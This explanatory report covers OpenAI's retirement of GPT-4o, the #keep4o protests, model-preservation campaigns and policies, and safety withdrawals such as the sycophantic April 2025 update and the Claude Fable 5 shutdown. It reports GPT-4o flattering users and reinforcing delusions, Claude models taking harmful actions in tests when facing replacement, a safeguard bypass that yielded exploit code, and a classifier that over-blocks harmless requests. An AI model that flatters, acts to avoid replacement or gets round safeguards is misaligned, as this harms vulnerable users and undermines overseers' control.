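While some users petitioned to keep GPT-4o, other people were suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on the model. In early February a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company. The Journal reports that they involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. Consolidation lets a court handle related cases together and does not mean that the judge found the claims true. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits, but it is machine-written, and the Journal's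 figure refers to a particular ruling.

In January, a mother whose son died by suicide filed a suit alleging that GPT-4o had coached him towards it. Another complaint alleges that a stalker used GPT-4o to write clinical-looking reports portraying a woman as dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

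The plaintiffs' lawyers took credit for the retirement. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, claimed in *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that the group had uncovered through its lawsuits that OpenAI knew from the start that the model was particularly dangerous. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

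The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count, so a large share of ChatGPT conversations in that period would have been with it. Most of the cases would probably have involved GPT-4o even if it had been no worse than other models. To show that it was worse, someone would have to compare how many cases each model had relative to how much it was used.

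There is better reason to think that OpenAI itself was worried. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials said in internal meetings they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. These sources are anonymous, but their account fits Altman's public comments in October and the router that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI also faced 13 lawsuits, which gave it an obvious reason not to announce that it was withdrawing a product because it was dangerous.

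Supporters of the model thought removing it was the dangerous choice. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who had a companion called Jayce, told the Journal that the removal could cause serious emotional harm and might lead to suicides. People on both sides were telling OpenAI that lives depended on its decision, and both could cite individual cases. Nobody outside the company had the data to compare how many people the model had helped, how many it had harmed, and how many its removal would harm.

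### What the protesters asked for

Lai's study covered nine days of the protest in August, but Wu followed it for eight months, from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so by this measure the February protest, which failed, was larger than the August one. However, posts on X probably understate the August protest, because the hashtag was new and much of the argument took place on Reddit.

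GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified the posts using definitions that Wu had written and tested. It marked 57,419 of them as having enough text to classify. Each of these could have only one main theme, but up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o and up to three demands, so the percentages for reasons and demands add up to more than 100. Each column below is a separate ranking.

| Main theme (% of 57,419 posts) | Reason (% of 22,879 posts that gave one) | Demand (% of 27,560 posts that made one) |
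|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and users' trust: 15.3 | Trust and relationship with the model: 36.7 | Accountability from OpenAI: 46.3 |
| Experiences with GPT-4o: 14.9 | Style and quality of its replies: 30.6 | Keep or restore access: 42.1 |
| Organising the campaign: 10.9 | Users' rights and fair treatment: 29.2 | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour: 20.8 |
| Rights and AI governance: 9.7 | No equivalent alternative: 28.2 | More control for users: 19.8 |
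| GPT-4o's distinctive value: 9.5 | Public value and ethics: 25.2 | Stop stigmatising users: 12.9 |
| Routing and other interventions: 7.9 | Personalised help and shared history: 11.4 | Rights and welfare of users or AI: 12.2 |
| Handling of the transition: 6.7 | Other: 1.6 | A fairer transition: 11.6 |
| Alternatives: 2.3 | | Long-term preservation: 3.5 |
| No clear main theme: 22.8 | | Other: 1.4 |
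| | | Compensation or other redress: 1.1 |

A relationship with the model was the most common reason given, though fewer than half of the posts that gave a reason mentioned one. About a third of the posts that gave reasons about users' rights gave no other kind of reason, a higher share than for any other main reason. Attachment was therefore only part of the opposition OpenAI faced, at least in what people chose to write.

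The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users and take responsibility for the effects. A company can do much of that and still switch the model off. About 20 per cent of all the classified posts asked OpenAI to keep or restore access, which a company has to refuse if it retires the model.

The objections to interference, which appeared in 5,746 posts, are more troubling. They covered routing, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. This broad category includes people who complained about poorer writing as well as people who wanted the safety measures removed. Still, the posts show that users can protest against measures meant to protect them, even when a popular model stays online.

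Only 1,331 posts, or 2.3 per cent, were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or using the API. Wu concludes that protesters were questioning whether anything could replace GPT-4o, rather than discussing how to switch. That fits with the complaint, made in 28 per cent of the posts that gave reasons, that GPT-4o had no equivalent. But a post that mentioned a rival service in passing would normally have been classified under another theme. People who had happily moved elsewhere were also unlikely to appear, as in Lai's study, so the figure can't show how many GPT-4o users found a substitute.

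The 2.3 per cent also depends on classifications that nobody has properly checked. Wu, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, has so far reported reliability results only for the classification of reasons. Five AI models and one person separately classified the same 200 posts. Agreement between the person and the majority of the models, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six main reasons. That is respectable for short, often ambiguous posts, but it relies on one person's judgement. Wu calls the results preliminary and plans to have more people check all three classifications. Those checks probably wouldn't change the large differences in the table, but they might change the order of categories a point or two apart.

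### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with the AI as a companion. In one, a lonely retiree grows dependent on the chatbot. In another, a user tries to guilt it into giving unsafe medical advice.

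Each conversation had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each model, which produced 2,100 replies. Another AI system then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including empathy, recognising a crisis and avoiding harmful advice.

Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Within the mental health conversations the difference was significant (p = 0.023), but there the newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

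Other qualities changed more. The average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 on the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Each of those averages comes from only five runs. But GPT-5-mini was worse at avoiding harmful advice, averaging 9.28 against GPT-4o's 9.70. The three models did not differ significantly on the researchers' overall safety score, which gives most weight to recognising a crisis. If these results are right, OpenAI's preference for "safer alternatives" was justified for the danger that features most in the lawsuits, but not for every danger.

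The test is much weaker evidence about what users felt. All three models scored close to the maximum for empathy, which left little room for one to score higher than the others. The lack of a statistically significant difference also doesn't prove that the models are equally empathetic, although Keeman and Keeman describe their empathy as "statistically identical".

The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, whereas GPT-4o's users in February were mainly being offered GPT-5.2. They used GPT-4o through the API, and unless they chose chatgpt-4o-latest, they tested an earlier version than the one in ChatGPT. In the scripted conversations, the models had no history with the user, which was part of what people said they were losing. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool, and the researchers have not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians.

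Keeman and Keeman suggest that users loved GPT-4o because its replies varied more, with occasional striking insights that people remembered. Their figures give this little support. Empathy scores varied only slightly more for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini, and they varied most for o4-mini, which nobody campaigned to save. The researchers reply that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, but it was also available in ChatGPT and was removed from it on the same day as GPT-4o. A simpler possibility is that people meant something else by empathy, such as warmth, flattery or a familiar voice, which a clinical scale isn't designed to measure.

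### What 0.1 per cent of users means

OpenAI apparently calculated its figure of 0.1 per cent from all users, including those who could not choose GPT-4o, which would understate the model's use among those who could. Free users, who had once had GPT-4o as their default, had not been able to choose it since August. Only people paying at least $20 a month could do so, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new chat.

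The share must have been higher among people who had the choice, but OpenAI has not published that figure. If, for illustration, one user in 20 was paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users, which is still a small minority.

It is also unclear how many people the percentage represents. Futurism multiplied it by 800 million weekly users and got hundreds of thousands. Quiroz-Gutierrez multiplied it by an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. OpenAI wrote of "0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day" but did not specify which total it meant. If it meant 0.1 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT on a given day, Futurism's figure could be several times too high, because the weekly total includes people who did not use ChatGPT that day.

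The smaller figure may also leave out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally. Somebody who talked to it every Sunday would be missing from the count on the other six days, and might have been as attached to it as a daily user. More people probably used it at least occasionally than on any one day, but the published figures don't show how many more.

Subscribers would have had little financial leverage even at the larger estimate. If 800,000 people paying $20 a month had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year. The company's chief financial officer had put annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, so the loss would have been about 1 per cent of revenue. If 100,000 had cancelled, the loss would have been $24 million a year, or about 0.1 per cent.

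Some users were on the $200 plan. If they made up a tenth of the 800,000, the loss would rise to about $365 million, still under 2 per cent of revenue. But not everyone who signed a petition would have cancelled, and OpenAI would have saved the expense of serving those who did. This estimate leaves out bad publicity and any loss of trust among other customers, which might have worried the company more. Replika's subscribers had far more leverage, because Luka depended on them for much of its income.

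### Why OpenAI did not reverse itself again

Several things had changed between the two removals.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Substitutes | GPT-5, which was faulty on its first day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Legal exposure | Press reports of delusions among users | 13 consolidated lawsuits, with others pending |
| Share of users | GPT-4o was the default for most people until its removal | 0.1% chose it each day, by OpenAI's count |
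| Outcome | OpenAI promised its return after a day and restored it for paying users | OpenAI did not bring it back to ChatGPT |

OpenAI's explanation is that by then it had given people what they asked for, with warmer models that users could adjust, and that almost everyone had moved to them. This probably explains why most ChatGPT users did not join the protest, but not why OpenAI could ignore those who did, since many of them plainly rejected the substitutes. The move is also poor evidence that people preferred the newer models, because OpenAI had changed the default, barred free users from going back and routed some of GPT-4o's most personal conversations to other models. Some subscribers may have stopped choosing GPT-4o only because another model kept answering.

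The two weeks' notice helped less than might have been expected. It gave users time to organise, and posting peaked around the retirement date. But users could not say this time that the model had vanished overnight, and OpenAI had planned for the protest instead of having to improvise on Reddit during a troubled launch.

The opposition also narrowed, which seems more important. In August, Fortune (2025) described developers complaining of degraded performance alongside users who had lost a model they treated as a therapist, friend or romantic partner. OpenAI could then calm several kinds of customer by restoring one model. By February, most complaints unrelated to attachment had been dealt with or forgotten, and the committed group that remained could leave with little financial harm to the company.

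The lawsuits, by contrast, gave OpenAI a reason not to give way. If it had restored GPT-4o a second time and another user had died, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had a powerful new argument. The judge ruled on consolidating the cases after the January announcement, so the consolidation can't have prompted the decision, but OpenAI already knew about many of the claims. The main evidence against this explanation is that OpenAI left versions of GPT-4o in the API and let business customers keep the model in Custom GPTs until April. If OpenAI had thought the model was dangerous for everyone, it would have moved faster. It may instead have thought that the danger came mainly from long personal conversations in the consumer app.

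Cost is a weaker explanation. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI charged API customers twice as much for input to GPT-4o as for input to GPT-5.1, which may mean that the older model was more expensive to run. But API prices don't necessarily reflect running costs, and OpenAI kept running GPT-4o for developers.

All these conditions changed together, so no one can say which of them was enough. Most plausibly, concern about harm, including legal liability, gave OpenAI a reason to retire GPT-4o, and the falling number of users made it safe to do so. If so, OpenAI mostly waited for the opposition to shrink instead of overcoming it. The wait lasted six months, and for at least the last three, its chief executive had publicly acknowledged that the model was harmful to some of its users.

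## Campaigns and company policies on preserving retired models, 2025–2026

On 28 February 2026, two weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, more than 30 people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users the model had helped. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), follows the campaign up to October and says OpenAI never responded to it. By then some campaigners had stopped asking for GPT-4o's return to ChatGPT and instead wanted OpenAI to promise to keep the model's weights or to give them away.

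### What the campaigners asked for

Calls to publish the weights began before the retirement. A petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release them under a non-commercial research licence. On 10 February, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the coming retirement a "calculated breach of trust". A Chinese translation, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), lists the demands: restore the old models in ChatGPT, publish their text-only weights and sign a public apology.

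Publishing the weights was never as popular as keeping the model in ChatGPT. By 11 October the research-licence petition had 472 signatures, while an older petition to keep GPT-4o available, open since April 2025, had 23,930. Wu's study of posts under the hashtag also found few demands for long-term preservation. Most supporters evidently wanted to talk to GPT-4o, which they couldn't do if OpenAI only stored the weights.

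In May, #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file asking it to restore access for paying users or sell a "Legacy Tier". Subscribers would pay an extra fee for a daily allowance of, for example, 50,000 or 200,000 tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text). OpenAI would make "no updates, no modifications" to the model. The campaigners argued that this would be good business because a frozen model needs no further training and the allowance would cap running costs.

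Much of the case file is about disability. It cites a survey of 645 people in which 65 per cent of respondents with disabilities called GPT-4o a significant or critical accessibility aid. Every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs. That unanimity suggests the survey mainly reached committed supporters, so it can't show how common these needs were among GPT-4o's disabled users. The survey is better evidence that some people relied on the model for more than company, and OpenAI could have asked them what they needed from a substitute.

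The UN's database for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance also includes a submission from the #Keep4o movement, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on Google's AI developer forum. According to the post, the submission criticises AI policy for favouring people with credentials and connections over people who use the systems. IHRB's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a human rights group's contribution, gives the dialogue's dates as 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the opening session, mentions about 1,600 written contributions, so inclusion in the database does not indicate that any government took up the #Keep4o submission.

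At the end of July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The coalition argued that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated the model a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. But that report came out seven months before the version the coalition wanted, and its ratings don't cover the mental health harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI. If OpenAI had not decided whether to publish the weights, the coalition asked it to at least promise not to delete them.

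On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts on X as BlueBeba proposed "archival open weights" for GPT-4o. Under this proposal, OpenAI would publish the finished model but keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold permanently.

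QbitAI describes the campaigners as asking for less and less over time. The request not to delete the weights fits that description. Publishing the weights would save OpenAI the expense of running the model, but the request to publish them is in one respect bigger than the one OpenAI refused in February, because OpenAI could never take the copies back.

### The last versions in the API

In April 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would also remove GPT-4o's first snapshot, dated 13 May 2024, from the API on 23 October. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the reasons as improving reliability and helping developers choose the right model. By mid-November the snapshot was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns.

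On 14 October OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining dated snapshots on 14 January 2027. The three months' notice was half the minimum its own policy usually requires. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason. In 2025 OpenAI had also given developers three months' notice for GPT-4.5, which was only a preview. A poster on OpenAI's community forum complained that the January shutdown lacked the required notice, but the thread had no replies by mid-November.

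These dates matter more to businesses than to most campaigners, who had already lost access in ChatGPT to the version they knew. A company with an old chatbot on its website has to find a replacement and test it over Christmas.

### Mourning and protest over other models

On 2 August 2025, before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, about 200 people attended a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had recently retired. In a eulogy quoted by Platformer, one of them said, "Maybe everything I am is downstream of listening to Claude 3 Sonnet." GovTech's *Which recently retired AI model had a real funeral?* describes mourners laying flowers before a shrouded mannequin representing the model. Staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI attended, and the evening ended with a ritual to resurrect the model.

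Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company notified developers on 21 January and retired Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 July, although Platformer wrote that it had announced the retirement in May. Users evidently still grieved despite six months' notice, though the notice may have prevented a fight. Days before the shutdown, one user wrote to Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. In *A letter to Kyle Fish on the retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, the writer says that the goal was to document the circumstances and that Anthropic had given the public no way to contact Fish.

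In the forum post about the UN submission, a user pleaded with Google to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro online, accused the company of repeating OpenAI's "bait-and-switch", and described the model's reasoning and creative depth as irreplaceable. Someone replied sympathetically and suggested the official feedback form. The post shows that the language of the GPT-4o campaign had spread to another company's users, but one person's post can't show how many of them shared the complaint.

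The requests on OpenAI's forum were mostly practical. One developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement", and another warned that losing an image model might break the visual identity of a game. Users also asked OpenAI to release the weights of Sora 2, its video generator, before shutting it down, and to keep two older text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter". Most of these threads had a few hundred to about 1,600 views, so these were scattered requests from individual developers rather than a campaign like #keep4o.

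### What Anthropic keeps, and why

Anthropic adopted its preservation policy in November 2025, three months after the funeral. The policy covers every publicly released model, as well as models that the company uses heavily internally from then on. Storing the weights is cheap, but Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of offering them rise roughly in proportion to their number.

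A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted the explanation about cost because OpenAI had about 100 models in its API. That number shows that a company can offer many models at once, but not that doing so is cheap. OpenAI has since been removing models from its API, and its April 2026 shutdown notice alone has more than two dozen entries.

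Anthropic lists four downsides of retiring models. Users lose models that some of them find especially useful or compelling, even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers lose the chance to study older models and compare them with new ones. The company also cites safety, because in tests some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Finally, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four concerns.

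Someone who is sure that Claude feels nothing can still support the policy for the first three reasons. The welfare reason raises harder questions for a later shutdown, because if a model's own interests count, a company would have to weigh them even if no user objected. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences about future models, but does not commit to acting on them. The interviews give the model no veto, whereas Blake Lemoine had wanted Google to obtain LaMDA's consent before experiments.

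Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying users of Anthropic's chat service can still choose the model and that developers can request API access. Users therefore lost much less than they did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

Anthropic justifies continued access to Opus 3 mostly by the model's value to people, saying that many users loved its playful and philosophical manner and researchers found it interesting to study. It also describes Opus 3 as its most aligned model at the time of release, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended.

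Anthropic also made a concession to the model's possible interests. When the company asked Opus 3 about its preferences, the model answered that it would like to share its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and promised to post the model's essays weekly for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. Opus 3 also described itself as "at peace" with its retirement. Anthropic warns that context and a model's trust in the company can bias such answers, so they are weak evidence that Opus 3 has preferences at all.

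Anthropic has not promised to treat other models the same way. It chose a popular model that it considered unusually well behaved, so it didn't have to weigh users' affection against a known danger. OpenAI had a harder decision with GPT-4o, which Altman had said was harmful to some of its users.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

In November 2025, Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. He follows the industry closely, but this is only one observer's comparison. There is little other evidence about Google's policy.

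A year later, OpenAI's deprecation page listed shutdown dates and replacements but not what would happen to the weights. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer accepted that GPT-4o would be retired and asked only whether the company would delete the weights or preserve them, even in storage that no outsider could access. OpenAI may well be keeping them, since companies have commercial and legal reasons to hold on to old models, but it hasn't promised to, so users can't count on it.

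OpenAI guarantees developers longer notice than Anthropic does. Anthropic's minimum for publicly released models is 60 days, which is roughly what it gave users of Claude Haiku 3 in early 2026. Notice mainly helps people who depend on a model for work, while a promise to keep the model's weights is more likely to reassure people who think of retirement as a death.

### Three ways to preserve a model

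The campaigners' proposals and Anthropic's policies include three main remedies, and each would leave a developer in a very different position if it later found that the model was dangerous.

| Remedy | What users get | If the model later proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights | No access, but the model could return | The model is already off, and the developer has to guard the files |
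| The developer sells continued access | The model itself | The developer can switch it off, against the wishes of its most loyal users |
| The developer publishes the weights | Copies that no company can take back | The developer cannot switch off other people's copies |

Keeping the weights is the cheapest way to preserve a model. *Open Source GPT-4o*, one of the petitions to publish them, includes a guess that the model has 200 to 500 billion parameters (individual weights). In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the files would take up 400 gigabytes to one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

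This remedy should also make it easier to switch a model off when the evidence of danger is uncertain. If managers turn out to be wrong, they can restore the service, and users lose only weeks of access. A commenter on *In remembrance of Sonnet 3.6*, a LessWrong tribute to another retired Claude model, urged people to think of shutdown as "an easily reversed coma" rather than a death. People who accept that comparison have less reason to fight a shutdown.

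But users still can't talk to a retired companion whose weights have been kept, and no study has tested whether a promise to keep them calms those users. The possibility of a return also gives them something to campaign for. GPT-4o's supporters were still organising eight months after its retirement, and they might have given up sooner if OpenAI had deleted the model and they had known. Keeping the weights therefore probably makes it easier to decide to switch a model off, but prolongs the pressure to switch it back on. For most models that seems a good tradeoff. Haggstrom's worry about theft applies only when a model is so dangerous that nobody should be able to run it again.

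Continued access gives attached users what they want, and it also prolongs their attachment. After several years, the users of a legacy service might be almost entirely people who had turned down every replacement and were paying extra to keep the old model. The company could afford to lose them because they would be few and bring in little revenue, but they would also be the people likely to suffer most from the model's withdrawal.

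The developer can still switch the model off, monitor conversations and route the riskiest ones to another model. Under the Legacy Tier proposal, OpenAI would give up much of this control by promising never to modify GPT-4o. If it then discovered a dangerous flaw, it would have to break the promise, leave the flaw in place or withdraw the model. A paid tier would be safer if the company guaranteed access for a fixed period and reserved the right to make safety changes.

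Publishing GPT-4o's weights would end users' dependence on OpenAI, and the campaigners have a reasonable case for it. *Open Source GPT-4o* points out that Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of two of its older Grok models. OpenAI has no rule against publishing weights, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI moves to challenge Meta and China with open-weight models* reports that it released two models of its own under Apache 2.0. GPT-4o is also old by the standards of 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, describes as reportedly on a par with leading American models. Criminals looking for a capable model to misuse would therefore have little need for GPT-4o.

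OpenAI has not publicly explained why it won't release GPT-4o's weights. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but he was writing about Kimi K3, and he added that he might be fine with open weights for models that posed that level of added risk.

GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable people is a more convincing reason not to publish the model. VentureBeat reports a critic's argument that its training made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, which could look like care in the short term. OpenAI could route a suicidal user's conversation to another model inside ChatGPT, but it could not do that for a copy running on somebody else's computer. Publishing a model that families blame for their relatives' deaths would also be hard to defend in court, whatever the merits of their claims.

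Many users would probably still have to pay a hosting firm to run GPT-4o, which is far too large for an ordinary laptop if the petition's estimate of its size is right. If that firm closed or changed its terms, they could move to another one with the same weights. *Preserve GPT-4o as Global AI Heritage*, by Xing Ying, instead proposes an international fund, costing $500 million to $1 billion a year, to preserve models of lasting value. The petition had 1,233 signatures. Such a fund could keep control of the weights and remove the commercial motive for retiring models, but several governments might then have to agree before anyone could switch one off.

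Publishing GPT-4o alone would probably add little to the danger from AI misuse. The greater risk is that users would come to expect the same for every model they loved, including much more capable ones. A company that had promised to publish its models when it retired them could no longer retire one as a precaution, because it would then have to publish the model and permanently lose control of it.

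## Models withdrawn for safety or by law, 2025–2026

Developers have withdrawn models and features because the developer or a government considered them harmful. In the three cases below, there is no public evidence that users' objections led to anything being restored. But two of the systems had been available for only a few days, so few people had time to become attached to them.

### A GPT-4o update that users wanted gone

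OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the withdrawal day by day. Staff monitored the update over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

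On Tuesday Altman announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users should get it later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI therefore withdrew the update in about two days, without notice, from a service with 500 million users.

The public complaints were about the update, so users were pushing OpenAI towards withdrawing it. The company's account does not mention anyone asking to keep the new version, though some people may have.

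Before the release, a small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it says can favour more agreeable replies.

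Users' preferences therefore helped a harmful version reach the public before anyone could have become attached to it. Tests of whether people like a model tend to miss dangerous behavior that people enjoy.

The rollback was easy partly because it came soon. People who already had a companion in GPT-4o got back the version they knew. If OpenAI had left the flattering version running for a year, the same people might have felt that the rollback changed their companion's personality, as Replika's users felt about changes in 2023.

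### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic the order to cut off foreign nationals.

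The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It gave no details of the security concern and applied even to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the order but announced the same day that it was removing both models for all customers, who had no warning. Its other models stayed available.

It is unclear how many people this affected. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who had access to it. Far fewer can have come to rely on it after three days.

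Some users did mourn Claude Fable 5. *Vibe Coding, Model-Loss Grief, AI Companions, and the Strange Morality*, a humorous essay on bubbles.town, describes Reddit users posting "RIP Claude Fable 5" and software developers venting their anger, though it is hard to tell from the essay how much of this was a joke. A petition started on 13 June, *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, drew 49 signatures, compared with more than 20,000 on the petitions for GPT-4o. Much of its wording follows Anthropic's statement. Its arguments concern fair process and the size of the risk, and it doesn't mention any bond with the model.

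The most influential objections came from security professionals. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By that evening it had over 40 signatories, including the chief executive of the security company Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media reported that the number later passed 100.

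The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from people who defend computer systems. They also said that other models, including Chinese ones, had the capability that worried the government. Officials would have found this objection, based on practical dependence and a claim that the danger wasn't real, harder to dismiss than grief.

Anthropic later published test results that support the second claim. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. But Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, and several signatories ran security companies that might have used the product. A government facing a real emergency would probably hear similar arguments from people with similar interests, and would have to judge quickly whether they were right.

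The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In its account of the negotiations, Anthropic credits this kind of technical work and doesn't mention the open letter. The letter may have made officials more willing to settle, but there is no public evidence that it did.

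The product returned with a new classifier that also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This resembles the routing that angered GPT-4o's users in September 2025, except that Anthropic notifies users when it happens.

A week after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic faced a second dispute over access to it, this time over the company's own decision. Anthropic had planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after 7 July and charge for it separately. After complaints online, it extended access as the deadline arrived, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then announced that its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans would include Fable 5 from 20 July, while subscribers on cheaper plans would still have to pay extra.

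Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this change mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

The two disputes concerned the same model and were a few weeks apart. In July, dissatisfied subscribers could move to a competitor, and Anthropic changed its plan. Cancelling subscriptions in June would not have hurt the Commerce Department. The comparison is imperfect because the July dispute was about price, and Anthropic had no safety concern to weigh against its customers' wishes. Anthropic also wanted the June order lifted, so users had no reason to pressure the company.

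### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service and work assistants are exempt unless they do this.

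The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), prohibits virtual partners and relatives for minors but does not ban companions for adults. Providers must not pander to users of any age so much that it causes emotional dependence or addiction and damages real relationships. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind users to watch the time.

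Article 20 requires a provider that is ending a service to tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, to publish a notice promptly. Under Article 24, a provider that discovers a major safety risk must take steps such as limiting functions or suspending the service. Together, the two articles appear to allow an emergency shutdown without warning. Neither sets a minimum notice period or requires the provider to consult users first. The rules also give users the right to copy their chat records and require providers to answer complaints.

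In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove the companions users had created in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the feature would end on 15 July, and described the change as a product adjustment. The next day, Alibaba announced that it would disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July.

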